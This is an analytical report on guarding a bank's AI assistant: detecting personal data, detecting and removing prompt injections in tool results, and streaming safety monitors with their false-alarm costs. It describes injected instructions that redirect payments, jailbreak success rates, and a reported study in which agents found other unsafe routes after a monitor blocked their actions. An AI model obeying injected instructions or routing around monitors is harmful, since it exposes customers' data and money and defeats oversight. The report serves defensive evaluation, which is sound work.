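Ray then repeated 389 of the tasks and compared each one with and without a gate. With the heavier gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off and five only when it was on. For the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that the gates caused some attacks to succeed by changing what the agent did next. That is plausible, but some of these differences may be due to chance. Without any gate, the same 389 tasks produced 45 successful attacks in the first run and 38 in the repeat, so outcomes varied even when nothing had changed. Comparing two ungated runs task by task would show how many of the 22 could be due to chance.

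*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment with agents that carry out transactions. A monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers caution that this finding comes from a single, unreplicated study.

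In a chat, the customer's next message can have the same effect as the agent's next attempt. If the bank's monitor stops a reply halfway, the customer will probably ask again in different words, and the model will write a new reply that may break C1 in a way the monitor doesn't recognise. Conversations recorded before the bank installed the monitor contain none of these second attempts.

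## How reliably personal data and embedded instructions are detected

A monitor can uphold C1 and C2 only if it can detect another customer's data and embedded instructions. Exact rules work well for card numbers but are useless for most names, so the bank has to rely on trained detectors for much of what the two conditions cover. The measured accuracy of these detectors depends heavily on which texts the testers chose and how they labelled them.

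### Patterns, checksums and context

A pattern for sixteen digits matches card numbers, but it also matches order numbers and payment references of the same length. A checksum rules out most of these. Card numbers follow the Luhn rule, which works like this for the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. This turns the 4 into 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s.
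2. If any doubled digit is above 9, subtract 9 from it. Here none is.
3. Add up all the digits. The 8, the seven 2s and the eight untouched 1s make 30.
4. Accept the number if the total is divisible by 10, as 30 is.

If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail. Only one of the ten possible last digits passes, so a random 16-digit reference has a 10% chance of looking like a card number. A bank whose replies contain 1,000 such references a day would get about 100 false matches. International bank account numbers have a stronger check, based on the remainder after division by 97. Only about one random number in 97 passes it.

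A checksum can also make a detector miss a real disclosure. A stranger's card number with one mistyped digit fails the Luhn check, but the customer has still seen fifteen correct digits. For a related reason, Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, leave checksums out of their detector for personally identifiable information (PII). It flags any number that the text presents as a card number, and a later step can apply the checksum. Leaving out the checksum also lets the detector catch partly masked numbers, which an application may want to examine.

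Some personal data, such as email addresses, are usually recognisable from their form alone. A string of ten digits is ambiguous without a nearby word such as "account", so rule-based systems often look for such words around a match.

### Names, places and messy text

The usual way to find names is named-entity recognition, in which a trained model marks the words that form a person's name, a place or an organisation. Presidio, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, combines this with patterns for structured data. A developer can also ask a general language model to list the personal data in a text.

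*Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compared these approaches on 100 clean, well-punctuated invented messages and 560 messy ones, which had typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or a mixture of languages. The table gives recall, the share of items found, except in the last row, which gives precision. Presidio had the same recall as spaCy alone on names and places because it used spaCy, an entity recogniser, to find them.

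| Type of data | Presidio, clean | Presidio, messy | Qwen2.5-3B, clean | Qwen2.5-3B, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's name | 96.7% | 95.1% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| Location | 72.5% | 45.7% | 93.8% | 47.1% |
| Email address | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Phone number | 80.0% | 76.3% | 100% | 100% |
| US social security number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |
| Card number | 90.0% | 70.0% | 100% | 54.3% |
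| Date of birth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.9% |
| Precision, all types | 75.5% | 74.4% | 92.5% | 92.0% |

Presidio had perfect recall on dates of birth, but on messy text only 49.2% of the items it flagged as dates of birth were correct, because it also flagged bare numbers such as "6574". This rule would constantly raise false alarms on a bank's replies, which are full of amounts and dates. Precision can also be low for postal addresses. *Scalable PII Discovery in Mobile App Databases via Hypothesis-Driven Search* (2026), which used a language model to search the data that apps store, reports 91.7% recall but 50.0% precision for addresses, although the data contained only 12 true addresses. Recall for phone numbers was 96.1%.

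A host that masks everything Qwen flags would still hide some of the items counted as missed. Zafar and Nowaczyk counted an item as found only if the model also gave it the right type. Qwen often labelled card numbers as social security numbers, and it often included a town in a longer address instead of listing it separately. Such a host would therefore leave less data unredacted than Zafar and Nowaczyk warn, since they treat all of the model's missed items (21.3%) as unredacted data. The type matters, however, if the host has to compare a card number with the customer's own cards. Qwen also returned unreadable output for 2.5% of the messy texts, which a fail-closed host would have to withhold.

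The same detector may work better on the assistant's reply than on the tool result, because the assistant's prose is probably closer to the clean set, while the reference lines in the tool result, which payers type, are closer to the messy one.

### Sensitive facts and partial identifiers

Much sensitive information, such as the diagnosis in "She was diagnosed with asthma", isn't an identifier like a name or number. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages, covering 51 types of personal data. Their "high sensitivity" group of types includes religion, health, sexual orientation, criminal offences and dates of birth.

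| Detector | F1, any overlap with the item | F1, exact boundaries | Recall, high-sensitivity data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER (entity recognition with adjustable categories) | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter (trained classifier) | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

Presidio does far worse here than in the test by Zafar and Nowaczyk, probably because it has no suitable rule for many of the 51 types. *PIIBench* (2026) found a similar gap when it ran eight published detectors on 48 types of data. All had an F1 below 0.14. The most precise detector, a model for financial text, was correct in 69.9% of what it flagged but found only 2.1% of the items it should have flagged, so a developer who saw only its precision might think it fairly good.

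The general language models were also better at detecting partial identifiers, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. Claude found 84% of them, GPT-4.1 78% and Presidio 2%. This matters for the bank because a customer may recognise someone's account from "the account ending 8473".

The language models' lead on sensitive data may shrink on real text. A language model wrote the test records, and Vats and colleagues acknowledge that it may have stated religion or illness more plainly than people do. The records also aren't assistant replies, so they give only a rough idea of how well any of these detectors would enforce C1.

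### What counts as a detection

The same detector can score very differently on two benchmarks because their labels follow different definitions. One dataset labels "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Hsu and Berlin wrote detailed definitions for 12 types of data and had a language model relabel two benchmarks accordingly. On one, 59% to 86% of all the positive examples for five types, including card and passport numbers, were positive only under the old labels. On the other, the new labels mostly added items, such as IP addresses inside web addresses.

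The new labels aren't clearly right. Two other language models judged a sample of the disputed cases in those five types and agreed with the new labels 68% and 72% of the time. The choice of labels also affects which detector looks best. Hsu and Berlin's small model had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under their own labels and in 9 of 14 under the original ones. To measure how well a detector enforces C1, a bank would have to write down what C1 covers and label a sample of its own replies.

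### Whose data it is, and who is asking

A detector that marks names gives the same result for "Maria Lopez sent you $40 on 3 September" and "Maria Lopez has $212 in her account". A customer is allowed to see the name in the first sentence because the payment is on her own statement, but giving her the second sentence violates C1. If a bank employee who handles Maria Lopez's account asks the question, the second sentence may be acceptable.

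In their test set, Vats and colleagues record whether a text discloses something about a person or only mentions a category, so "Religion: Hindu" in an employee record counts as a disclosure and the word "religion" in a policy document does not. *PII-Bench* (2025) tests whether a system can identify whom each item concerns and which items are needed to answer the user's question, so that the host can mask the rest. Its strictest score requires the system to get the person, the words and the type of data all right. This task is closer to C1 than ordinary detection is, but an item needed for the answer may still be forbidden. Answering "How much does my neighbour owe?", for example, requires data that C1 forbids.

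The bank therefore needs a second step after detection, such as comparing each detected item with a list of what this person may see, drawn from her accounts. The host has to build the list from her login, not from the tool result. If the lookup returns a stranger's record by mistake, a list built from that record will let every item in it pass.

A list of permitted names would still let through the sentence about Maria Lopez's balance, because her name is on the customer's statement. If the host also required every amount in the reply to appear in the customer's record, it would catch the $212, but it would also flag a correct total the assistant calculated from several payments. To check facts in ordinary prose, the host needs a model that reads the reply, the question and the record together. The published recall for names is weak evidence of how well such a model would perform.

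### Blocking, masking and replacing

Once a check flags something, the host can block the whole text, mask the flagged words or replace them. Microsoft's financial tutorial blocks any reply containing credentials, and denies tool results containing personal data until they are redacted. Blocking makes sense for a password, since the assistant has no good reason to show one and the customer loses little if the check is wrong. But if the host also blocks replies containing names, a false alarm could deprive the customer of an entire correct explanation.

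Masking keeps the rest of the reply, but it requires the detector to find the exact words. If the detector marks "Tom" and misses "Reed", most scoring rules count the name as detected, but the customer can still read half of it. In the REDACT results, the OpenAI Privacy Filter's F1 fell from 0.512 to 0.171 when scoring required exact boundaries, while the two general language models lost only about 0.04. Some of these errors may be harmless, because marking an extra word hides too much rather than too little.

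Even a perfectly placed mask may not protect the person. The customer can still identify the person from "[NAME] at number 14 is two payments behind." To uphold C1, the host would also have to remove the house number, or remove the whole sentence.

Replacing personal data can preserve more of the text's meaning. Consistent labels such as "Person A" and "Person B" show the reader when two sentences concern the same person. Realistic invented names read more smoothly, but a customer reading a bank's reply might take them for real ones.

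Labels are more useful in the tool result, before the model reads it. The host replaces "Maria Lopez" with "Person A" and keeps a private table of the substitutions. When the model writes "Person A sent you $40", the host restores the name if the customer is allowed to see it. The model can't disclose a name it has never read. Names in a structured record are in known fields, so the host needs a detector only for free text, such as the reference line. Any name the detector misses still reaches the model.

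*GLiNER Guard* (2026) prioritizes recall where real personal data are expected, on the grounds that a missed item is worse than a false alarm. This is easier to justify when the host masks the flagged words. If the host blocks whole replies, a detector set to catch nearly everything may make the assistant unusable.

### Finding instructions in a tool result

The host can enforce C2 before the model reads a tool result by classifying the result and rejecting it if it looks suspicious, by finding and deleting any embedded instructions, or by extracting only the data the agent needs.

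Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, tested classification and deletion on 1,800 documents from two question-answering datasets. They inserted instructions for purposes such as phishing and advertising at the beginning, middle or end of each document. Existing detectors performed poorly. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, prompted to detect injections, flagged 76.1% of the clean documents in TriviaQA, which includes untidy web text, but only 2.6% in SQuAD, which consists of well-written passages.

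A small classifier trained on SQuAD documents caught 92% to 100% of the attacks in both SQuAD and TriviaQA. It raised no false alarms on clean SQuAD documents but flagged 12.4% of the clean TriviaQA ones. A tool result such as a bank account record doesn't look like an encyclopedia article, so a developer should expect similar false alarms when using a detector trained on ordinary prose.

The simplest way to delete injected instructions was to run the classifier on each sentence and drop the ones it flagged. The alternative was to train an extraction model to copy out the injected instruction, which the software then removed. The researchers tested both methods on the same Llama model, with instructions at the end of TriviaQA documents, where attacks were most effective. Without a filter, 47% to 83% of attacks succeeded, depending on their wording. Dropping flagged sentences reduced this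 to 0.1% to 14.4%, and the extraction model reduced it to 0.1% to 3.4%. The extraction model did worse on instructions in the middle of a document, where up to 19.2% of attacks still succeeded.

Deleting text after a false alarm barely affected accuracy. On clean documents, the Llama model answered 77.8% of questions correctly without a filter, 78.0% when the software dropped flagged sentences, and 77.8% with the extraction model. This is presumably because most documents contain many sentences that the question doesn't depend on. Deletion could do more harm in a payment record with a single reference line, because that line could be the answer.

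### A second model that deletes the instruction

In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary language model as the guard, with no extra training. The guard checks each tool result for injected instructions and copies out any it finds. Because the copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, the software searches the tool result for the same words in the same order and deletes that passage. The agent then continues with what is left.

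They tested this in AgentDojo, which Ray used to test gates, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. With no defence, attackers achieved 54.5% of their goals. With GPT-4.1 also acting as the guard, they achieved none. The guard missed 0.13% of contaminated results and flagged 0.56% of clean ones. Under attack, the agent completed more of its tasks with the guard (72.0%) than without it (64.3%), because it no longer followed the attackers' instructions.

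Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the guard model. GPT-3.5 missed 60.2% of contaminated results. Adding a definition of prompt injection to its instructions reduced that to 15.7% but raised its false alarm rate from 0.06% to 11.2%. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 62.6% of clean results. When allowed to reason before answering, it instead missed 75.7% of contaminated ones. A model of the same family with 32 billion parameters made almost no errors of either kind.

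### Extracting only the expected fields

In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) start by filtering tool results without looking for planted instructions. When the agent decides to call a tool, a language model states which data it expects back, in what format and within what limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. The model then extracts only the matching data from the result, and everything else, including any planted instruction, stays out of the agent's context.

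This doesn't work when the agent needs long free text, such as an email that the user wants summarised. For such cases, Yu and colleagues added a module that passes the text to a language model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the module prompts the model to delete the words that triggered the call.

The table shows results from both AgentDojo studies. Their attack results aren't directly comparable, because Shi and colleagues counted an attacker's goal as achieved if any of four wordings worked, while Yu and colleagues reported figures for the most effective of three.

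| Study and agent model | Check on tool results | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | None | 54.5% | 64.3% | Not measured |
| | Trained classifier | 18.9% | 29.7% | Not measured |
| | Guard model deletes text | 0.0% | 72.0% | Not measured |
| Yu and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | None | 26.5% | 56.3% | 61.9% |
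| | Trained classifier | 4.1% | 31.4% | 39.2% |
| | Extraction plus deletion | 0.5% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | None | 29.8% | 66.0% | 83.5% |
| | Trained classifier | 6.3% | 36.3% | 37.1% |
| | Extraction plus deletion | 0.1% | 47.4% | 45.4% |

The last column matters most to a bank, where most conversations presumably involve no attack. With Qwen3-32B, the combined defence cut completed tasks almost in half. Extraction alone caused about half that loss, leaving 63.9% of tasks completed. It already removed most of the risk, with an attack success rate of 0.8%, compared with 10.3% for no defence, averaged over the three attacks and the runs with no attack. The deletion module often mistook ordinary data for a trigger, and models that reasoned more made this mistake more often.

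The trained classifier in the table is a DeBERTa model from the company Protect AI. In Shi and colleagues' test, it flagged 28.4% of clean tool results and missed 22.0% of contaminated ones. Chen and colleagues got very different error rates when they tested a DeBERTa detector from the same company, possibly in a different version. It flagged under 1% of clean documents but caught fewer than 12% of attacks unless the attack told the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

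The bank's account record already has separate fields, so ordinary code could copy the dates and amounts and leave out the reference lines. No model would need to read an attacker's words, but the assistant couldn't tell the customer what a payment was for. Extraction also can't detect a false value in the right format. In Yu and colleagues' example, a user wants to send a payment to a doctor, and the injected text gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address passes because it has the format the extraction step requires.

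### Instructions that belong in the data

Many documents contain legitimate instructions. A landlord may write "please pay by standing order from October" in a payment reference, and an invoice tells its reader where to send the money. If a customer asks the assistant to pay the invoice, she wants it to follow part of that text. If she asks only for the total, the same text should not affect what the assistant does. Whether the assistant should follow an instruction therefore depends on whether the customer has authorised the action, not on the wording.

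A guard can compare an instruction with the customer's request, and Shi and colleagues expect their guard to notice when an instruction departs from the user's task. This is harder when the attacker's goal resembles the task. For example, an instruction to change the recipient of a payment stands out less when the customer has just asked to make one. Ray tested small models on pairs of examples in which the same words came from the user in one and from a tool in the other, and found that the models often can't use the source of an instruction to tell the two apart.

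A warning from the bank's security team might quote a typical injected instruction so that customers can recognise it. A classifier that has learned such phrases will flag the warning, and a guard that deletes them will remove the example the customer asked about. C2 as worded would also forbid the quotation, because it bars every embedded instruction from the context, whether or not the model obeys it. The bank could narrow C2 to instructions the customer hasn't authorised, but then no check could tell from the tool result alone whether C2 was met.

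Defences of this kind generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them. *AgentArmor* (2025) calls defences based on prompts and filters "easy to defeat" for this reason. However, automated adaptive attacks achieved only 0.34% of their goals in Shi and colleagues' own test.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose that one reply in 1,000 violates C1, and that a check catches 95% of violations and flags 1% of acceptable replies. Out of 100,000 replies, we would expect these numbers:

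| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates C1 | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Satisfies C1 | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9%. The check correctly passes 99% of acceptable replies, but there are so many of them that the 1% it wrongly flags outnumber the violations. Catching every violation would barely raise the share of real alarms, to 100 of 1,099. To make half the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to just under 0.1%.

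Precision on a benchmark can therefore be badly misleading. In the test by Zafar and Nowaczyk, every text contained personal data, usually several items, so the test could not measure how often a detector raises false alarms on texts without any. Hsu and Berlin instead set each detector's threshold by limiting how often it raised alarms on 100,000 real conversations from WildChat, and then compared recall. This is a better guide to performance on ordinary traffic, but it is less useful for the bank's traffic, where almost every reply contains permitted personal data.

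If the bank automatically blocks every flagged reply, it will block more than ten acceptable replies for each violation it stops. That may be worthwhile for something as serious as a leaked password, but it is hard to justify for a first name. Staff review avoids blocking good replies, but at two minutes each, 1,094 alarms would take about 36 hours. Staff also can't review a reply while it streams, because a customer won't wait two minutes for the next sentence. They can review a pending transfer before it goes ahead, or a finished reply after the customer has read it.

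A second automatic check can filter the alarms first. If it keeps 95% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 90 real and 50 false alarms remain, so roughly 64% are real. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both are language models that tend to misclassify the same sentences, the second will remove fewer false alarms.

Embedded instructions are probably rarer still in most tool results. If one result in 10,000 contained one, the GPT-4.1 guard in PromptArmor would raise about 570 alarms per 100,000 results, of which about 10 would be real. GPT-4o, which flagged only 0.07% of clean results and missed 0.23% of contaminated ones, would raise about 80 alarms, of which about 10 would also be real. A developer who looked only at missed attacks would choose GPT-4.1, but GPT-4o would produce about one-eighth as many false alarms. The harm from a false alarm depends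 on how the system handles flagged results, since deleting a few words from a harmless result usually does less harm than rejecting it.

By reviewing alarms, the bank can measure the check's precision but not how many violations it misses. In the example, the five missed violations are among 98,906 unflagged replies, and a random sample of 1,000 of those has only about a 5% chance of including even one. The bank can estimate the miss rate by adding invented customers to a test copy of its database, prompting the assistant to disclose their data, and counting how many disclosures the check lets through. This estimate applies only to the kinds of disclosure that the testers thought to try.

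## When stopping early helps and what a wrong stop costs

A monitor that reads a reply as it streams checks it hundreds of times, and any of those checks can raise a false alarm and stop the reply, whereas a check on the finished reply runs only once.

In the earlier example of the delay-*k* rule, the monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000. At that rate, a host that stops at the first flag stops 33% of harmless 400-token replies (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰). A host that waits for a second flag anywhere in the reply stops only 6%. To keep false stops at 1% when the host stops at the first flag, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless token in 40,000.

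These figures are for independent errors, but real errors tend to cluster. In the last column below, the overall error rate is still 0.1%, but half of all false flags are followed by another on the next token.

| The host stops a harmless 400-token reply after | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 33% | 18% |
| Two flags anywhere | 6% | 10% |
| Two flags in a row | 0.04% | 9.5% |

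When errors cluster, the same number of them fall in fewer replies, so fewer replies are stopped at the first flag. But clustering also removes most of the benefit of waiting for a second flag before stopping. The numbers in both columns are only illustrative, so a developer has to measure false stops per reply on real traffic.

Waiting also lets more text through. At 50 tokens a second, the next token arrives only 0.02 seconds later, but it may be the neighbour's surname. If the monitor reacts only to the name itself, a short name may not produce a second flag.

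### Weighing a stop against the rest of the reply

Let *p* be the probability that the rest of the reply would do harm, *L* the size of that harm, and *W* the loss from cutting off a harmless reply. Stopping is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently when *p* is above *W*/(*W* + *L*). If the bank considers a leak 50 times as bad as a wrong stop, it should stop a reply once the probability of a leak passes about 2%.

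The threshold for stopping changes as the reply goes on. A stop can prevent the whole disclosure if it comes before the neighbour's name reaches the customer's phone, but after that it can prevent only what the model would have added. If that further harm is just twice as bad as a wrong stop, the threshold rises to 33%. A stop is therefore most valuable before the violation, when the monitor has the least evidence that one is coming.

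### Stops that come before the harmful words

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, compared when monitors stop a reply with when it becomes harmful. They chose 300 replies in which the unsafe passages were easy to locate. Annotators marked the explicitly harmful tokens, and the first marked token counted as the onset of harm. Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and the 7-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor, both trained on token labels, stopped far more replies near the beginning than the annotators' onsets justified.

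Fang and colleagues attribute the early stops to isolated keywords. But all 300 replies did become harmful, so the monitors may instead have correctly predicted the harm. Telling these explanations apart would have required harmless replies with similar openings. The results are also reported as distributions of positions across all the replies, which don't show how many tokens early a monitor stopped any particular reply.

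Their own monitor, NExT-Guard, stopped replies much closer to the marked onsets. It needs no token labels. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers typically pick the 32 features that best separate safe from unsafe conversations, and the monitor stops the reply when the weighted sum of those features passes a threshold.

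NExT-Guard also had a higher average F1 on replies than the best of the other streaming monitors, 84.3 against 77.0. Nearly all of that lead came from SafeRLHF, one of the three test sets. On BeaverTails, NExT-Guard scored lower than the other monitor, 81.2 against 84.6.

### Forecasting how the reply will continue

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predict, Don't React* that a monitor should stop a reply before the harmful words appear. They give the example of a reply that begins "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no instructions yet but would in most continuations. Their monitor, StreamGuard, estimates the average harm of the likely continuations.

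Four language models each wrote four continuations of every selected prefix to produce the training targets. A safety classifier scored the 16 completed replies from 0 to 1, and the average became the target. If twelve replies scored 1 and four scored 0, the target would be 0.75. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier also makes forecasts, but it learned from the single continuation in each training example. Averaging over 16 continuations gives a less noisy target for the same prefix.

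The team also tried using the highest or lowest of the 16 scores instead of the average. Training on the highest score makes the monitor flag a reply if any continuation would be harmful, while training on the lowest makes it flag a reply only if all of them would. They measured when the monitor stopped 813 unsafe replies and how often it wrongly stopped the harmless replies in XSTest, counting a reply as stopped after two consecutive flags.

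| Monitor (8 billion parameters) | Stopped on time | Stopped late | Never stopped | Harmless replies stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, average | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

"On time" is a generous measure. A stop qualifies if it comes at any point up to the end of the sentence in which the harm begins, so a monitor that stopped every reply at its first token would score 100%. Because the harm began in the first sentence in 91% of the replies, the test provides little evidence about replies that turn harmful after a long harmless opening.

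The forecast also depends on which model is expected to finish the reply. After "Your neighbour's balance is", one assistant might write "not something I can share" while another would give the amount. When Kavumba and colleagues used only continuations from Llama 3 8B, the monitor stopped 93.8% of unsafe replies on time and 5.2% of harmless ones. With continuations from Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. The bank would therefore want a monitor trained on continuations from its own assistant.

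Even with a perfect forecaster, a host would stop some harmless replies. If 60% of the replies that begin in a certain way turn harmful, the correct forecast is 0.6, and a host that stops replies when the forecast reaches 0.5 also cuts off the 40% that would have stayed harmless. A perfect detector would avoid these errors, but it could act only once the harmful words existed, which is too late if the host has already released them.

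### Warning several tokens ahead

Control engineers use reachability analysis to find every state from which a system will end up in a forbidden one, such as the speeds and distances at which a car can no longer avoid a wall. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies this to text. The state is the model's activations at the latest token, and the forbidden region is text that a classifier rates as offensive.

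A small network learns to estimate the worst safety score that the text will reach from each state onwards. Training works backwards from the end of a completion. At each token, the target is roughly the lower of that token's score and the estimate for the next token, so an unsafe ending lowers the estimates for the tokens before it.

This monitor raised its alarm an average of 7 to 10 tokens before the offensive text, or 0.14 to 0.2 seconds at 50 tokens a second. A host could stop in that time without holding back any text, but false alarms were frequent. With Llama 2 7B, the monitor flagged 98.5% of offensive completions and 25% of inoffensive ones. About 14% of that model's completions on the BeaverTails test set were offensive, so around 61% of the alarms would be false.

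The method assumes that the model always picks the most probable token, so each state has exactly one continuation. Most chat assistants draw tokens at random, so the same state can lead to harmless or harmful text. The experiments covered only offensive language, which is easier to recognise from a few words than a violation of C1.

Karnik and Bansal also tried redirecting the model instead of stopping it, by making small changes to its activations when the monitor raised an alarm. This made 73% of Llama 2's offensive completions inoffensive, but some no longer made sense. One included a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". A bank would have to check a redirected reply for accuracy before sending it.

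### A second judgement before the stop

A reply about preventing overdoses may contain the words "how to overdose", and a monitor that stops it at "overdose" cuts it off before the part that makes it harmless. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a second model that runs only when the monitor flags a reply. The second model predicts an outline of the rest of the reply, then reasons about the text so far and the outline together to classify the reply as safe or unsafe. The host stops the reply only if both models classify it as unsafe.

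FreoStream was tested on four sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and on jailbreak attempts. GPT-5 judged the outcomes. The base monitor was the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model, with 0.6 billion parameters.

| Model being monitored | Measure | Base monitor | FreoStream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Harmless requests refused | 28.37% | 7.20% |
| GPT-4o | Successful jailbreaks | 17.18% | 12.51% |
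| DeepSeek-R1 | Harmless requests refused | 19.38% | 9.37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Successful jailbreaks | 8.60% | 6.35% |

The drop in jailbreaks came from extra training of the base monitor. With that training but without the second judgement, 12.03% of jailbreaks on GPT-4o succeeded, and the refusal rate rose back to 28.71%. The second judgement thus prevented about three-quarters of the wrongful refusals but let through about half a percentage point more attacks. Refusal rates on ordinary requests would be much lower, because the test sets contain only cases that are easy to misjudge.

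A larger base monitor also reduces wrongful refusals. Without a second judgement, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream refused 11.41% of the harmless requests to GPT-4o, although it let through more jailbreaks than the smaller monitor.

The second model reviews a flagged reply while the main model keeps writing, and it can write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. If that takes one second, the main model produces about 50 more tokens. Wang and colleagues measure total running time, which doesn't show how many of those tokens reach the reader. Withholding new text during the review would add only a short pause, and only to flagged replies.

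### Checking each sentence while the model writes the next

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reader one sentence behind the model. The host collects tokens until a punctuation mark ends the sentence, then sends the reply so far to the monitor. While the monitor checks it, the model writes the next sentence into a hidden buffer. The host releases each sentence only after it passes the check.

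If the system holds back each sentence until it is complete, the monitor can wait until then to decide whether to stop, with more evidence than it had at the first suspicious word and before the customer has seen any of the sentence. But if the monitor needs the next sentence to work out who "he" is, the customer will already have seen the first one.

To estimate the delay, the researchers replayed replies averaging 160 tokens in 16 pieces of about ten tokens each, so a "sentence" was often only a clause. One check took 36 milliseconds, so pausing the model for all 16 would add 576 milliseconds. If the model keeps writing during the checks, the added delay is 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because the model takes at least 62.5 milliseconds to write the next ten tokens, longer than a check takes. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes faster than the monitor can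 check, and the added delay is 102.5 milliseconds.

Those figures compare when the complete reply is ready. The customer also waits for the first piece, which takes 0.2 seconds to write at 50 tokens a second and 0.036 seconds to check.

Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and 7.41% of safe replies at some point. Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream averaged 69.6% and 9.3%, though Qwen3Guard had fewer false alarms on two of the sets. The largest difference in detection was on StreamSafe, which Yu, Wang and colleagues built, and SentGuard was trained on its training portion. As in the StreamGuard test, sentences are counted from the start of the reply, so an early flag on an unsafe reply counts as a success even if it comes before the harm begins.

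Classifiers made for finished text raised many false alarms on prefixes, as in the test by Li, Sheng and colleagues. When run after every sentence of the replies in StreamSafe, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen flagged 45.4% of safe replies at some point, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59.4%. SentGuard's training data included unfinished replies, labelled according to the text up to that point.

### Whether early stops save computing

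Stopping an unsafe reply also saves the tokens the model would have written after that point. SentGuard saved an average of 64 tokens per unsafe reply on BeaverTails and 451 on WildGuardTest, with the other three sets in between. At 50 tokens a second, that is 1.3 to 9 seconds of generation.

These savings apply only to unsafe replies. If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe, saving 451 tokens on each unsafe reply saves less than half a token per reply on average. But if the host wrongly stopped 7.41% of replies and generated a new 160-token reply for each, it would produce about 12 extra tokens per reply on average. On ordinary traffic, the reason to stop early is to limit what the reader sees, since stopping early saves little computation and may add some.

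### What the developer receives after a halt

Anthropic's classifiers wouldn't enforce the bank's C1, but the company's documentation describes the choices any host faces after a halt. When a classifier stops a streamed reply, the API, the interface through which the developer's software calls the model, reports "refusal" as the stop reason. *Streaming refusals*, Anthropic's guide from May 2026, warns that this comes with no message for the user. Unless the developer adds one, the customer sees a reply that breaks off.

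The same guide requires the developer to reset the context by removing or rephrasing the turn that led to the refusal, or by clearing the whole conversation. Otherwise the refusals continue. The customer can therefore lose the earlier part of the conversation, as well as the reply, after a wrong stop.

The developer could also overlook the halt. Anthropic points out in *Refusals and fallback* (June 2026) that a refusal counts as a successful web request, so software that watches for errors will miss it. Anthropic recommends logging every refusal as a separate event and tells developers to discard any partial output as incomplete.

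After a mid-stream refusal, Anthropic charges the developer normal rates for the input and the output already sent, even though that output is discarded. If the input is 5,000 tokens and the classifier stops the reply after 300, the developer pays for all 5,300. In June, Anthropic didn't charge for refusals that came before any output, but by September it did in the categories where it measures few false positives.

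### Continuing the reply or starting again

A second model can often answer a request that the classifiers on the first one refused. For Claude Fable 5, the model that the June guide covers, a developer can name up to three fallback models, and the API tries them in order. What happens to the partial text depends on how the developer requested the reply:

- With streaming on, the partial text stays, and the fallback model continues from it. A marker in the stream shows where one model took over from the other.
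- With streaming off, the API drops the partial text, and the fallback model answers from the beginning.

The first option partly conflicts with the advice to discard partial output, but a customer reading a stream has already received the text. Continuing from that text avoids showing them two different openings.

Amazon's Bedrock doesn't offer this automatic fallback, so developers there retry from their own software. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes a discount for retrying within five minutes, which covers the cost of storing the conversation again for the second model. The developer can repeat the original request exactly, so that the new model starts afresh, or add the partial output for the new model to continue. On Anthropic's own service, that choice depends on whether the output is streamed.

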